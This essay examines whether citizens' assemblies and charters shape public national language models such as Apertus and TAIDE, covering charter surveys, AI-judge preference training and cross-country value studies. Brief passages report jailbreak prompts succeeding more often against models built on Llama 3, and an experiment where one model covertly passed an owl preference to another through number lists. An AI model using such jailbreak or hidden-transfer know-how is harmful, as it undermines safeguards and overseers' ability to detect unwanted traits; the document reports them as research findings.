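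A person's answer may not reveal why they gave it. A participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. A model trained only on their conclusions could not predict how either would judge a true report that caused a riot. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend asking people both to answer the question and to rank the values at stake in a particular situation.

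Asking citizens directly takes time and money, so a builder may want a language model to answer in their place. One study found that simulated groups were less varied than real ones and usually resembled people aged 18 to 44 more than older people. They also tended to reproduce what people thought their community believed rather than what they believed themselves.

### The Swiss citizens' assembly

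An assembly gives people time to learn about a subject and change their minds. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that the centre organised with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then selected 40 people.

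The lottery corrected some of the imbalance among the volunteers. Almost half of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 37.5% of the assembly. People firmly on the political right made up 11% of those who answered the questionnaire, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the assembly. However, a lottery among volunteers can't correct for differences between people who answer such letters and the roughly 90% who don't.

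The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues, and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical practice. None of the proposals concerns how a language model should answer a question. Apertus appears once, as an example of a project that needs long-term funding.

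The assembly came closest to discussing a model's values when it called for AI that respects human rights and "Swiss values", including neutrality, humanitarianism and democracy. On the veil question, a neutral model might set out both sides, while a humanitarian one might defend the people a ban affects. A developer trying to follow the assembly would have to decide which value mattered more.

There is no sign that the assembly changed how Apertus answers, and its proposals contain little that the developers could apply. The EPFL AI Center describes the results as a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political reflection, which obliges nobody to act. The participants had more control over the agenda than ordinary survey respondents, so they avoided the problem that Arnstein found when officials asked mothers about playgrounds. But a group that can discuss anything about AI may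 never discuss a model's charter. To influence Apertus, the assembly would have needed to see the charter and some contested answers, and the developers would have needed to promise a response.

The organiser also had a stake in the subject. The main expert speaker came from the EPFL AI Center, and EPFL helped build Apertus. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI, though this may only be because they had learned more about it. Still, an institute that wants a credible verdict on its own model should probably let someone else choose the speakers.

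### Taiwan's alignment assemblies

Taiwan has made the strongest claim that citizens' discussions shaped a public model. In 2023 its Ministry of Digital Affairs collected opinions through Polis and then held workshops in Taipei and Tainan. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, said in 2024 that these events had "co-created" constitutional documents for training TAIDE, the language model led by Taiwan's science council. In the ministry's meeting transcript, *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Tang says the team was using transcripts of the workshops to align TAIDE and agrees that this meant Anthropic's constitutional method.

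The workshops were not well suited to asking citizens what a model should value. *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that most participants were volunteers who had already contributed to an ideas competition, and the others were invited experts. Designers were heavily over-represented. The discussion drifted from AI's effects on society towards policy tools, and the conclusions covered questions such as whether workers or employers would benefit from automation, how to label AI-generated work and what the government should regulate.

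These conclusions are hard to turn into rules for a chatbot. A demand for mandatory labels doesn't help a model choose between two answers about a veil ban, or about Taiwan's relations with China. Tang also said that people in Taipei and Tainan had very different expectations of AI's role in the community. Both cities were helping to shape the same model, so someone must have reconciled their wishes, but it is unclear who did so or how.

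Tang described the process several times, so material from the workshops probably entered TAIDE's training at some stage. But there appears to be no public comparison of the model with and without that material, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, so it is unknown whether the workshops changed any of TAIDE's answers.

A larger assembly in March 2024 had a clearer effect, though on a law rather than a model. According to *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the government sent 200,000 text messages at random, received 1,760 valid replies and brought 447 people together online in 44 groups. They discussed how large platforms should use AI against misinformation and how strictly the state should regulate those platforms. The ministry raised their concerns with international AI companies the next month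 and linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law.

TAIDE helped combine the groups' proposals into a package, which Tang says 85% of the assembly supported. Legislation followed with support from several parties, and advertisements impersonating other people fell by 94% within a year, by Tang's account, though other measures may have contributed to that fall. The assembly had an advantage over the 2023 workshops because the government was already drafting a law and could use its advice. Devine and colleagues similarly note that vTaiwan's earlier discussions had usually led to a decision by Taiwan's parliament, while their own experiment had no such decision at the end.

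### Living constitutions

Polis deals with contested values by leaving them out, and an assembly may never reach them. In their proposal for a Danish model, Beltoft and colleagues suggest writing the disagreement into the constitution. They call the result a living constitution, because citizens and developers would keep revising it, and they give each provision one of three labels:

- **Settled:** nobody has a serious objection after discussion. Most provisions should belong here, including those based on human rights.
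- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith. The constitution contains a main version and at least one minority version, which has the same standing.
- **Underdetermined:** the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open until someone uses the model, for example because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

Any participant could ask for a provision to count as contested, but would have to show that the dispute is about values rather than facts, that it has survived informed discussion, and that it divides social groups rather than just individuals. A dispute over how the model should discuss a veil ban would very likely qualify. The same committee would write both the main version and the minority version of a contested provision, since a minority version written by someone else might be worse. The committee would review contested provisions regularly and could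 later make a minority version the main one.

Recording the minority version in the constitution alongside the winning one would let people see which groups repeatedly lose, which ordinary majority voting can hide by recording only the winning side. If the views of Danish Muslims, for example, ended up as the minority version in every revision, anyone could notice and ask whether the process was fair. The losing side would also have a text ready for the next attempt.

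The weakness is that the labels don't determine what the model does. Beltoft and colleagues say that on contested provisions the model could present the range of reasonable views, follow the main version unless an operator selects another, or decline and refer the user to a person. They leave this choice to training and deployment. Citizens could therefore spend months recording their disagreement about veils, and a developer would still decide whether the chatbot sets out both sides or refuses to discuss the subject.

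### Whether bad-faith citizens could take over

Beltoft and colleagues tested their process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens. In the standard version, developers held half of the committee's 50 seats, and citizens chosen by lot held the rest. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens proposed a provision and 50 reviewed existing ones, and the committee could handle 20 items.

The simulation labelled every provision as harmful or harmless, but its actors could not see the labels. Honest citizens mistakenly proposed something harmful 5% of the time. Honest committee members judged proposals correctly 85% of the time, while malicious members voted for harmful proposals 95% of the time. A proposal passed if at least half of the committee supported it. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the provisions in the final constitution were harmless.

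They tried three kinds of attack and looked for the largest share of malicious citizens at which at least 95% of runs still succeeded:

| Attack | What malicious citizens do | Largest share withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Propose harmful provisions | 55% |
| Mixed | Half of them use each of the other two methods | 65% |
| Dilution | Flood the committee with false claims that provisions are contested | 80% |

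Dilution is less dangerous to the constitution's text, but it can stall the committee. On average across all shares of malicious citizens, it left 2,737 items waiting at the end of a run, and only 40% of harmless proposals had been adopted. Even when every citizen was honest, 465 items were still waiting and only 77% of harmless proposals had been adopted. A real project would probably face far more honest citizens than saboteurs, so it might gain more from a faster committee than from better defences.

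The thresholds depend on the assumption that every developer is honest. If *b* of the 50 members are malicious, the expected number of votes for a harmful proposal is 0.95*b* + 0.15(50 − *b*), which reaches the necessary 25 when *b* is about 22. If developers hold 25 seats and are all honest, about 88% of the citizens on the committee must be malicious before a harmful proposal is likely to pass. If citizens held every seat, 44% would be enough.

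The same arithmetic explains why, when a large majority of citizens were malicious, the typical share of harmless provisions rose from 58% to 100% when developers held three quarters of the seats instead of half. The citizens on the committee could no longer reach a majority even if they all voted together. But a dozen honest citizens could also do little to stop malicious developers. If 22 of the roughly 37 developers acted in bad faith, a harmful proposal would have an even chance of passing.

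Citizens would lose influence under this protection even if none of them were malicious. In practice, nobody can see which proposals are harmful, and developers may honestly mistake an unwelcome proposal for a dangerous one. If most citizens wanted the chatbot to discuss veils more openly and the developers worried about complaints, the developers could win every time with three quarters of the seats.

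Philadelphia's rule that both sides had to agree might protect the constitution with a smaller tradeoff. Suppose developers and citizens each held 25 seats and a proposal needed a majority of both groups. Under the simulation's assumptions, a harmful proposal would get fewer than four votes on average from 25 honest developers, so it would almost never pass, however many of the citizens were malicious. An honest majority of citizens could also stop malicious developers. But either group could block good proposals, so the project would need a way to break deadlocks, such as a decision by parliament or a larger group of citizens.

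Distributing the committee's seats well doesn't help if the developers ignore the committee. Beltoft and colleagues call this "participation washing", and admit that they can't prevent it by design and can only urge developers to take citizens' contributions seriously. A ministry that pays for a model could go further and require, as a condition of the grant, that the developers train the model on the committee's text, publish a comparison with a version trained without it, and publicly give their reasons for refusing to use any provision.

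## From a written charter to trained behaviour: the Swiss model Apertus

Such a requirement would achieve little if training could not turn the committee's text into behaviour. This step is transmission, the third of the five conditions, and Apertus is the best-documented attempt at it by a public builder. Its developers wrote a charter, surveyed Swiss residents about it, trained the model to follow it and published the instructions they used. The training rewarded answers that an AI judge rated closest to the charter. But there is little evidence that the charter's particular content made much difference to the model's answers.

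### The charter

The Swiss AI Charter, dated August 2025, has 68 numbered clauses in 11 articles and is a little over two pages long. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, it draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism, consensus-building and multilingualism. Their report credits individuals with the data, training, evaluation and infrastructure but doesn't name who wrote the charter, so a citizen who objects to a clause cannot tell who decided to include it.

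The table below lists the articles, along with the percentage of survey respondents who thought chatbots should follow each one.

| Article | Main demand | "Always" (%) | "Always" or "usually" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | Clear, accurate and useful answers | 75.2 | 93.0 |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | Verified facts, sound reasoning, admitted uncertainty | 87.1 | 96.8 |
| 3. Respectful communication | Courtesy across cultures, without taking sides too soon | 70.3 | 91.4 |
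| 4. Preventing harm | Safety first, and refusal of dangerous requests | 91.3 | 97.8 |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | Open explanation of trade-offs | 67.6 | 92.5 |
| 6. Professional competence | Background information, but no licensed advice | 61.8 | 88.1 |
| 7. Collective decision-making | Consensus, local solutions, gradual change | 61.0 | 87.5 |
| 8. Autonomy and boundaries | Respect for choice and privacy | 72.6 | 90.7 |
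| 9. Long-term orientation | Attention to later generations and slow-building risks | 59.5 | 86.0 |
| 10. Human agency | Human control, and no separate interests for the AI | 70.2 | 91.3 |
| 11. AI identity and limits | Honesty about being an AI | 66.1 | 88.5 |

Article 10 requires that humans always keep ultimate control and decision-making authority. The system should serve intended human purposes and have no interests of its own, including self-preservation or a desire for power. Its answers should also support people's independence and discourage unhealthy reliance on it. These clauses protect people from AI, but they give the public no authority over the people who build it. The article also doesn't specify which humans should be in control. For example, it doesn't establish whether a chatbot should follow a user who wants a frank verdict on a veil ban or the company running it, which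 has forbidden the subject.

Much of the charter would suit a chatbot from any country. The most distinctively Swiss part is Article 7, which favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local and decentralised solutions, and "steady, careful steps" over "abrupt or radical shifts". These are political positions, even if most Swiss people hold them. Someone who thinks that climate change or the national debt calls for drastic action could reasonably complain that the public chatbot has a built-in bias towards their opponents.

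### Asking people about a finished text

After drafting the charter, the developers recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Respondents read each article in full and said to what extent AI chatbots should follow it, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". The developers based their results on the roughly 88% of respondents who passed a basic attention check.

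Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that an average of 97.3% of respondents agreed, excluding neutral answers. The individual results they list seem to average slightly less, between 96% and 97%. When neutral answers are included, about 91% of all answers were favourable. The developers conclude that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

That conclusion goes too far. The respondents were not a random sample, and each article combined three to nine clauses. Someone who wanted a chatbot to be polite but also to condemn injustice had to give a single answer to Article 3, which covers both courtesy and neutrality. About a fifth of the answers were "usually/probably yes". The people who gave them apparently had exceptions in mind, but the survey didn't ask what they were.

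The timing also limited people's influence, because respondents could only approve or reject what the developers had already written. They could not add an article or choose between two versions, and there is no sign that their answers changed the text. On Arnstein's ladder, this is a rather weak form of consultation. In Barry's terms, the respondents were lucky that the developers had written something they liked.

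The more basic problem is that people who disagree about a particular case can approve of the same principles. In March 2021, 51.2% of Swiss voters supported a constitutional ban on face coverings in public. Voters on both sides could have endorsed almost every article of the charter. An opponent of the ban could cite the clauses on discrimination and personal autonomy. A supporter could cite the clause on exploitation, if they believed that families force women to wear veils, or the one on supporting democratic processes. Basing the charter on the Swiss constitution doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the constitution now contains the ban. Devine et al. and Yao et al. found the same kind of gap between general values and particular cases.

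A second task in the Swiss survey, ranking the 11 articles by importance, was more informative because it made respondents choose between them. They put knowledge and reasoning first by a wide margin, and also ranked preventing harm and human agency highly. Collective decision-making, long-term orientation and resolving value conflicts were among the lowest-ranked articles. Respondents therefore gave low priority to some of the most Swiss parts of the charter, and to the article most needed when principles clash.

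These rankings could have helped decide which principles should take priority when they conflicted. But the AI judge's instructions contained the whole charter without any order of importance, so the judge had to balance the articles itself.

### How much room a charter leaves

An experiment with a different constitution suggests how much that balancing can matter. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separate criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. They had AI models score answers on 89 of these criteria, then weighted the scores and added them up. To set the initial weights, they had the models rank answers using the constitution as a guide.

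They then increased the weight for making conservative arguments and reduced the weight for making liberal ones by the same amount, leaving the other weights alone. They used the new totals to choose training answers for three models with 12 to 20 billion parameters. All three became more conservative in their answers to questions about American politics, even on topics missing from their training. By changing the weights, the researchers could make the models' political leanings vary about as widely as those of models from different companies.

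The experiment shows that two builders could start from the same constitution and end up with models of noticeably different politics. It doesn't measure how much two well-meaning judges would differ, because the researchers changed the weights on purpose. Gaebler and colleagues point out that even detailed principles usually leave a lot of freedom in how to balance competing aims. Their method at least makes the weights visible, whereas in Apertus any weighting of the 68 clauses took place inside the judge.

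### Sorting the questions

The developers scored answers against the charter only for questions they treated as controversial. To find these, they used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to rate each question from 0 (the answer is objective) to 3 (the answer depends fundamentally on ideology). Their instructions gave whether parents should be able to withdraw their children from certain lessons as an example of a 3, and the main causes of inflation as an example of a 1, although economists of different schools disagree about those causes.

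To test the sorting, the developers collected 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. The volunteers all agreed on only 52% of the questions, and any two of them agreed 66% of the time. The classifier's 73% accuracy therefore looks respectable, but the low agreement suggests there is no neutral way to decide what is controversial. A conservative and a progressive might disagree about whether a question about gender is contested or settled. The volunteers and the people who wrote the instructions all came from the research community.

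The controversial set contained 72,698 questions, or 16% of the total. For the other 380,537, the developers scored answers with a reward model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The charter influenced this larger set only through one candidate answer per question, which a Qwen model wrote while playing a character based on the charter. If the classifier mistakenly put a politically sensitive question in this set, the reward model scored its answers without using the charter.

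### Collecting and scoring the answers

The developers then gathered answers to the controversial questions from five models, two versions of Meta's Llama and three of Alibaba's Qwen. They told each model to answer either as someone from a collection of 200,000 invented people or as a persona based on the charter. For the veil question, the answers might have included those of a devout villager, a secular teacher and a careful Swiss mediator. This was a sensible way to get answers that openly disagree, which Bhatia and colleagues found necessary for changing a model's values through preference training. The developers added ten answers from Apertus itself.

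Qwen3-32B then acted as the judge. The developers gave it the charter, the question and one answer, and asked it to rate the answer from 1 to 9. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, probabilities of 60% for a 7, 30% for an 8 and 10% for a 6 would give a score of 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.2.

The clauses are numbered so that the judge can base its rating on particular ones. But the judge's instructions ended with an order to reply only with the numerical rating, without thinking or explaining. There is therefore no record of how the judge applied the clauses, and nobody can look up whether an answer about veils lost points for taking sides, for reinforcing a stereotype or for being too long.

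The developers tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B add one obvious flaw after another to a good answer, such as wrong dates, contradictions or spelling mistakes, and then checking whether the judge could put the versions in the right order. This measures whether the judge can detect obvious flaws, but not whether it would distinguish fundamental rights from partisan opinions as Swiss people would. Asking the survey respondents to rate some of the same answers could have helped test that.

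### How the scores changed the model

Apertus learned from the scores through an algorithm called quantile reward policy optimization, or QRPO. The developers chose it because it did better than direct preference optimization on the larger model. QRPO uses an answer's rank instead of its raw score. Its quantile reward, *Q*, is the share of Apertus's own ten answers that the answer equals or beats. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all questions and answers:

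(*Q* − *b* log *Z* − *b* log(*p*₁ / *p*₀))²

Here *p*₀ is the probability that the model would have given this exact answer before this stage, and *p*₁ is the probability that it would give it now. A smaller *b* lets the model move further from its starting point. The developers set *b* to 5 divided by the length of each answer, which gave about 0.03 on average. *Z* equals *b*(e^(1/*b*) − 1) and keeps the probabilities consistent with one another. The expression is zero when *p*₁ / *p*₀ = e^(*Q*/*b*) / *Z*, so training pushes the model toward this ratio.

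Suppose that Apertus's ten answers to the veil question score 4.1, 4.8, 5.2, 5.5, 5.9, 6.3, 6.6, 7.0, 7.4 and 8.1. Four answers from other models would then have these targets, if *b* is 0.03:

| Judge's score | Own answers equalled or beaten | *Q* | Target for the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 33 times as high |
| 7.5 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 times as high |
| 7.2 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | One twenty-fourth as high |
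| 5.6 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | Almost zero |

In practice, training moves the model only part of the way towards these targets. It makes an answer more likely only if the answer scores at least as high as about nine tenths of the model's own answers. In the example, the judge rated two answers almost equally, at 7.5 and 7.2, yet training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. If the first declined to take a position and the second set out both sides, this difference of 0.3 points would help teach Apertus to decline.

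The developers reduced this risk somewhat. They found that the judge was slightly more accurate when it compared two answers directly, so they had it rank the five best answers that way. The final ranking still depended on how one model interpreted the charter.

Because rewards are based on rank, the best answer gets the same reward whether it follows the charter closely or is just less bad than the others. The charter can therefore only select from the answers that Llama, Qwen and Apertus produce. If a citizens' committee added a clause asking for something that none of these models does, the training would have no example of it to reward.

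### What Apertus borrowed

Apertus's developers pretrained the model themselves but relied on foreign models for much of the later training. Qwen3-32B sorted the questions, wrote some of the answers, judged them, and produced the flawed answers used to test the judge. Skywork's reward model, used for uncontroversial questions, was built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained on 26 million pairs of answers.

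For each of those uncontroversial questions, the developers trained Apertus on one good and one bad answer. The good answer had to score higher than all ten of Apertus's own, so it always came from Llama or Qwen. This is an efficient way to improve a weaker model, but it means Apertus learned by imitating the two companies' models wherever they did better.

Borrowed models can pass on their values through the text of their answers, as may have happened with WildChat. A reward model can also pass on the biases of the people or models whose preferences it learned from. Gaebler and colleagues found that ordinary reward models largely reproduced a gender bias deliberately included in their preference data. Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases found in commercial systems, so its principles on discrimination don't seem to have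 protected it from such problems.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a less obvious way for one model to pass its preferences to another. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers and trained a second model on those lists. The second model became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The lists never mentioned owls, so a filter for unwanted opinions would not have caught this. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so Apertus, which has its own base model, is probably safe from it. A national model built on Llama and trained on Llama's answers might be vulnerable.

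National models built on foreign ones, such as SEA-LION, TAIDE and Latam-GPT, are generally more exposed to inherited values. A charter added at the end of their training has to overcome whatever the earlier stages taught them, and the people who wrote it may not know what that was.

The borrowing weakens citizens' choices less when those choices are specific. If a charter required the model to present the main arguments for and against any proposal in a Swiss referendum, judges from Alibaba, Meta and Anthropic would probably agree on which answers comply. A charter that only tells the model to separate rights from partisan positions leaves more to the judge's interpretation. Alibaba must follow China's rules on political content in its public services, so its judge might give a low score to a frank answer about Taiwan. There appears to be no published test of this with the Apertus charter.

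Such a test would be fairly easy because the developers have released so much. Someone could have three judges from different companies score the same answers and count how often they disagree about the best one. Schlag describes the judges as "a diversity of strong open-weight AI models", but the technical reports on Apertus 1.0 and 1.5 each name only one for the charter. Using several would reduce the influence of any single company's habits on the result. Citizens could then discuss the answers the judges disagreed on, since those are likely to be where the charter is unclear.

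### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The Swiss partners released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). It can process images and audio as well as text, and its developers replaced most of the post-training. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe the new process, which compares with the old one as follows:

| | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of general quality | Skywork's reward model, built on Llama | Two Qwen models |
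| Answers used in general preference training | Apertus, Llama and Qwen | Apertus, plus a pool of 24 models for the 70B version |
| Questions used with the charter | 72,698 controversial ones | 8,354 about safety |
| Judge of the charter | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Judge's output | A number or a ranking | Written feedback |
| Released models trained this way on the charter | 8B and 70B | 8B only |

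The new charter training, called self-distillation policy optimization or SDPO, has four steps:

1. Apertus answers a question.
2. The judge reads the answer and the charter, and writes advice on how the answer could follow the charter more closely.
3. With this advice added to the question, Apertus recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives similar probabilities without the advice.

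If an answer to the veil question argued only for a ban, the judge's advice might be to include the case against one. The one-sided passages would then be less likely. This method is easier to check than the old one because outsiders can read the advice and see how the charter is being interpreted. The developers have published the judge's instructions, so a critic could generate such advice for any question.

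The choice of questions is disappointing for anyone interested in politics. The developers tried several sets, including PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries discussed values and controversial subjects. They chose a set of English safety questions because it produced the best alignment with the charter. A model probably learns little about how to discuss a referendum from questions about dangerous requests, and most people already agree on the right answers to those questions.

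The developers also accepted a weaker effect from the charter to protect Apertus's other abilities. Apertus followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers than when Qwen did so, with a win rate of 73.2% compared with 67.4%. But its mathematics scores fell by about 3%, so the developers chose Qwen. They had good reason to worry about performance. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that weaknesses on important tasks still make the model less competitive. But there is no sign that anyone outside the project had a say in this trade-off.

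The same concern led the developers to release the larger, 70B model without the charter training. In early tests, the training seemed to damage the model's abilities, especially in mathematics. After the release, they traced the damage to an inconsistent setting in the software that splits text into tokens. Public AI, a non-profit that hosts Apertus, says in its announcement *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* that the new version strengthens adherence to the charter. Both models' adherence scores may have improved, but only the smaller model received the charter training.

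### Whether the charter made a difference

Apertus 1.5 has a test for how well its answers match the charter. Before the charter stage, the developers used preference training to improve the general quality of the answers. For the 8B model, the judge rated answers only on helpfulness, yet the model's score on the charter test rose by 22.5 points. The 70B model's score rose by 21.3 points after similar training.

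The likely explanation is that the charter mostly describes what any good assistant does. A clear, accurate and polite answer does well on Articles 1, 2 and 3, whatever country it comes from. A developer who had never seen the charter could therefore have achieved much of the same improvement, so a high charter score is poor evidence of public influence.

The developers came closest to testing the charter itself after the release, when the software problem had been fixed and they put the 70B model through the charter stage. Compared with the released model, this version scored 2.4% higher on charter alignment and 1.1% higher on coding, but 1.2% lower on conversational ability. Xu and colleagues call the gains modest and say they were larger for the 8B model.

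The developers use AI models to score the benchmarks that need a judge, so the charter score was probably assigned by another model rather than by Swiss residents. An average gain of 2.4% might also mean either slightly better answers on every subject or large changes on a few, such as religion.

Anyone can look into this for the 8B model, because the developers have published the versions from before and after the charter stage. A researcher could ask both versions about the veil ban in many ways and compare their answers. They would need to leave out the recommended system prompt, because it contains a summary of the charter that might influence both versions.

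Even this would measure the effect of the training stage, not of the charter's content. Qwen's advice might have had the same result if it had been based on any other sensible list of principles. To isolate the content's effect, the developers would have to train the model twice from the same starting point, using charters that disagree. One could keep the clause telling the model not to take sides too soon, and the other could tell it to defend minorities' rights openly. If both models discussed veils the same way, citizens would gain nothing from winning an argument about that clause.

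Anthropic used this design in its experiment with a public constitution and found small differences between the models. No one appears to have done the same with Apertus. It is therefore plausible that the charter shapes Apertus's behaviour, but this is unproven for questions on which citizens disagree. The evidence is strongest for broad qualities such as helpfulness, which the model would probably have had without the charter.

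Charter training takes little compute. For the 8B model, it took two hours on 128 processors, or 256 processor-hours, while pretraining the first 70B version took about 6 million processor-hours. A public institute could have enough compute to train a small model on a dozen competing charters.

### The promised revision

When they published the charter in 2025, Hernández-Cano and colleagues said that the Swiss AI Initiative planned to open it to "further refinement through a democratized process" involving institutions, communities and others. The preamble also includes a promise that the charter will change through public participation. This would be the obvious way to give people a part in writing a text they already liked.

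As of December 2026, no such revision appears to have taken place. The initiative has renamed the document the Apertus Charter, but Xu and colleagues cite the version from the first report. In EPFL's announcement, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), co-lead Martin Jaggi says that the new model incorporates feedback from the first release. The improvements listed there are technical, and the announcement doesn't mention the charter. In his 2026 slides, Schlag says that the charter reflects "our current view on how AI models ought to behave". This is accurate, since researchers wrote the charter and can change it when they like.

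Neither the citizens' assembly at EPFL nor the feedback expected from Lumo's users amounts to a revision of the charter.

Because the training is so quick, developers revising the charter could train a small model on each proposed version of a disputed clause and show citizens how each model answers questions about veils, neutrality or assisted dying. Citizens would then choose between answers they could read, rather than between principles that almost everyone accepts, as in an ordinary consultation. They would also see before the vote whether the choice of clause changes the model's answers.

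## Whether public models show different values

If citizens' choices affected a public model, one might expect its answers to differ from those of ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers have compared dozens of models from several countries, but hardly any public ones. Because a difference between two models can have many causes, these results are weaker evidence about citizens' influence than they may seem.

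### What a difference would prove

Suppose Apertus set out both sides of the veil debate in 80 of 100 conversations, and a commercial chatbot did so in 60. The Swiss charter might explain the gap, but other possible causes are the web pages that the Apertus team filtered out, the example answers from WildChat, or the language the testers used. A weaker model might also give vaguer answers, which testers could mistake for balance.

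Equal scores would be just as hard to interpret. The training might have failed to pass on the charter, or Apertus might have acquired its behavior from the models that supplied and judged its training answers. Swiss people might also want the same things from a chatbot as a company's customers do, in which case a public model that followed their wishes perfectly would score the same as a commercial one.

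Citizens influence a model if it would have behaved differently had they wanted something else. The most direct test therefore compares two versions of the same model, as Anthropic did with its public constitution. Comparisons between countries can still test the weaker claim that a model built in a country will reflect that country's values without deliberate effort. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for such models, has said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture".

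### Knowing a culture and sharing its values

Chae and colleagues gave ten models 787 multiple-choice questions about the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Norway, mostly from citizenship tests and other exams. One question was which of four festivals was not a major holiday under Korea's Joseon dynasty. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 87.59% on the Korean questions, 15.87 points higher than Naver's HyperClovaX. It scored 26.87 points higher than Thailand's Typhoon on the Thai questions. Apart from the United States, China was the only country where a domestic model scored highest.

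The local model HyperClovaX scored at least 14 points higher on the Korean questions than the large French and Chinese models. On average, the ten models scored 77% on questions about their own country and 65% on questions about other countries, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). Two of the ten home-country scores also came from American models, and every model scored at least 83% on the American questions.

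All these figures measure knowledge, not values. A model could name every Joseon festival and still discuss women's rights in a way that most Koreans dislike.

Chae and colleagues also had 15 native speakers rate longer answers from 1 to 5 on criteria that included how well they fitted the country's norms. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. For Norway, GPT-4o scored 5.0 on norms and AI Sweden's Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.8. The questions dealt with matters such as greetings, taboos and food, which limits what the scores show about values, and only two Norwegians took part. They gave Nordic-Llama3 1.3 for fluency, so bad Norwegian may have lowered its other marks. When the models had to continue a passage from a Korean novel, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 for cultural fit and GPT-4o scored 4.3, though with only three raters.

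The study had no Swedish questions, so it never tested AI Sweden's model, the only public one of the ten, on its own country.

As well as differences in knowledge, it found one difference in values, in what the models refused to do. The test combined ten harmful requests with 75 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These attempts succeeded 15.6% of the time against Meta's Llama 3, and roughly two to three times as often against Nordic-Llama3 and Typhoon, which are both based on it. The builders probably didn't intend this, and there is no sign that any citizens asked for it. A national model can therefore differ from a foreign one for reasons unrelated to what the public wants.

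Stereotypes can also be used to test knowledge separately from agreement, since someone can recognise a prejudice without sharing it. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering et al., 2026) asked models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a statement as a stereotype. The models answered yes far too often. With English prompts, they correctly answered no for only 13% to 21% of the statements that are not familiar stereotypes in the United States. Prompts in Dutch or Chinese often improved the results, even when the question was about a country where that language isn't the main one. A public model that did better on this test would be more useful to a Dutch newspaper checking its articles, but the score wouldn't show whether the model's own answers were prejudiced.

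### Whether models take after their developers' countries

Two studies that come closer to measuring values seem to contradict each other. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models reflect the countries that produced them. They asked four models whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 answered in English, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 answered in Chinese.

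Each statement counted towards one or more of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, on a scale from −2 to +2. For example, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory scored −2 on individualism. The American models tended to support a ban on unpaid internships, which the researchers interpreted as a dislike of unequal power, while the Chinese models tended to oppose it. On all six dimensions, the two pairs of models differed similarly to how Americans and Chinese people differ in surveys.

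However, this comparison left out every statement on which the two pairs agreed. That is like judging how far apart two parties are by looking only at the votes on which they split. Negru and colleagues also published each model's average over all the relevant statements, and those averages give a different picture:

| Dimension | Gap between the two countries' averages | Gap between GPT and Llama | Gap between DeepSeek and Qwen |
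|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Individualism | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Achievement over quality of life | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | under 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Indulgence | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

In this small sample of four models, those from different companies in the same country were further apart than the two countries' averages on five of the six dimensions. The models had also helped decide how each statement should count, although human checkers mostly agreed with them.

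*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) reports a common American tilt as its main finding. The researchers gave eight models a 24-question survey based on Hofstede's work, with 50 simulated respondents for each model. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences on six dimensions, each with a midpoint of 50. Five of the eight models were closer to the United States than to the other five countries compared. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest, with a total distance of 52, or less than nine points per dimension. The two DeepSeek models were further from China than from any other country.

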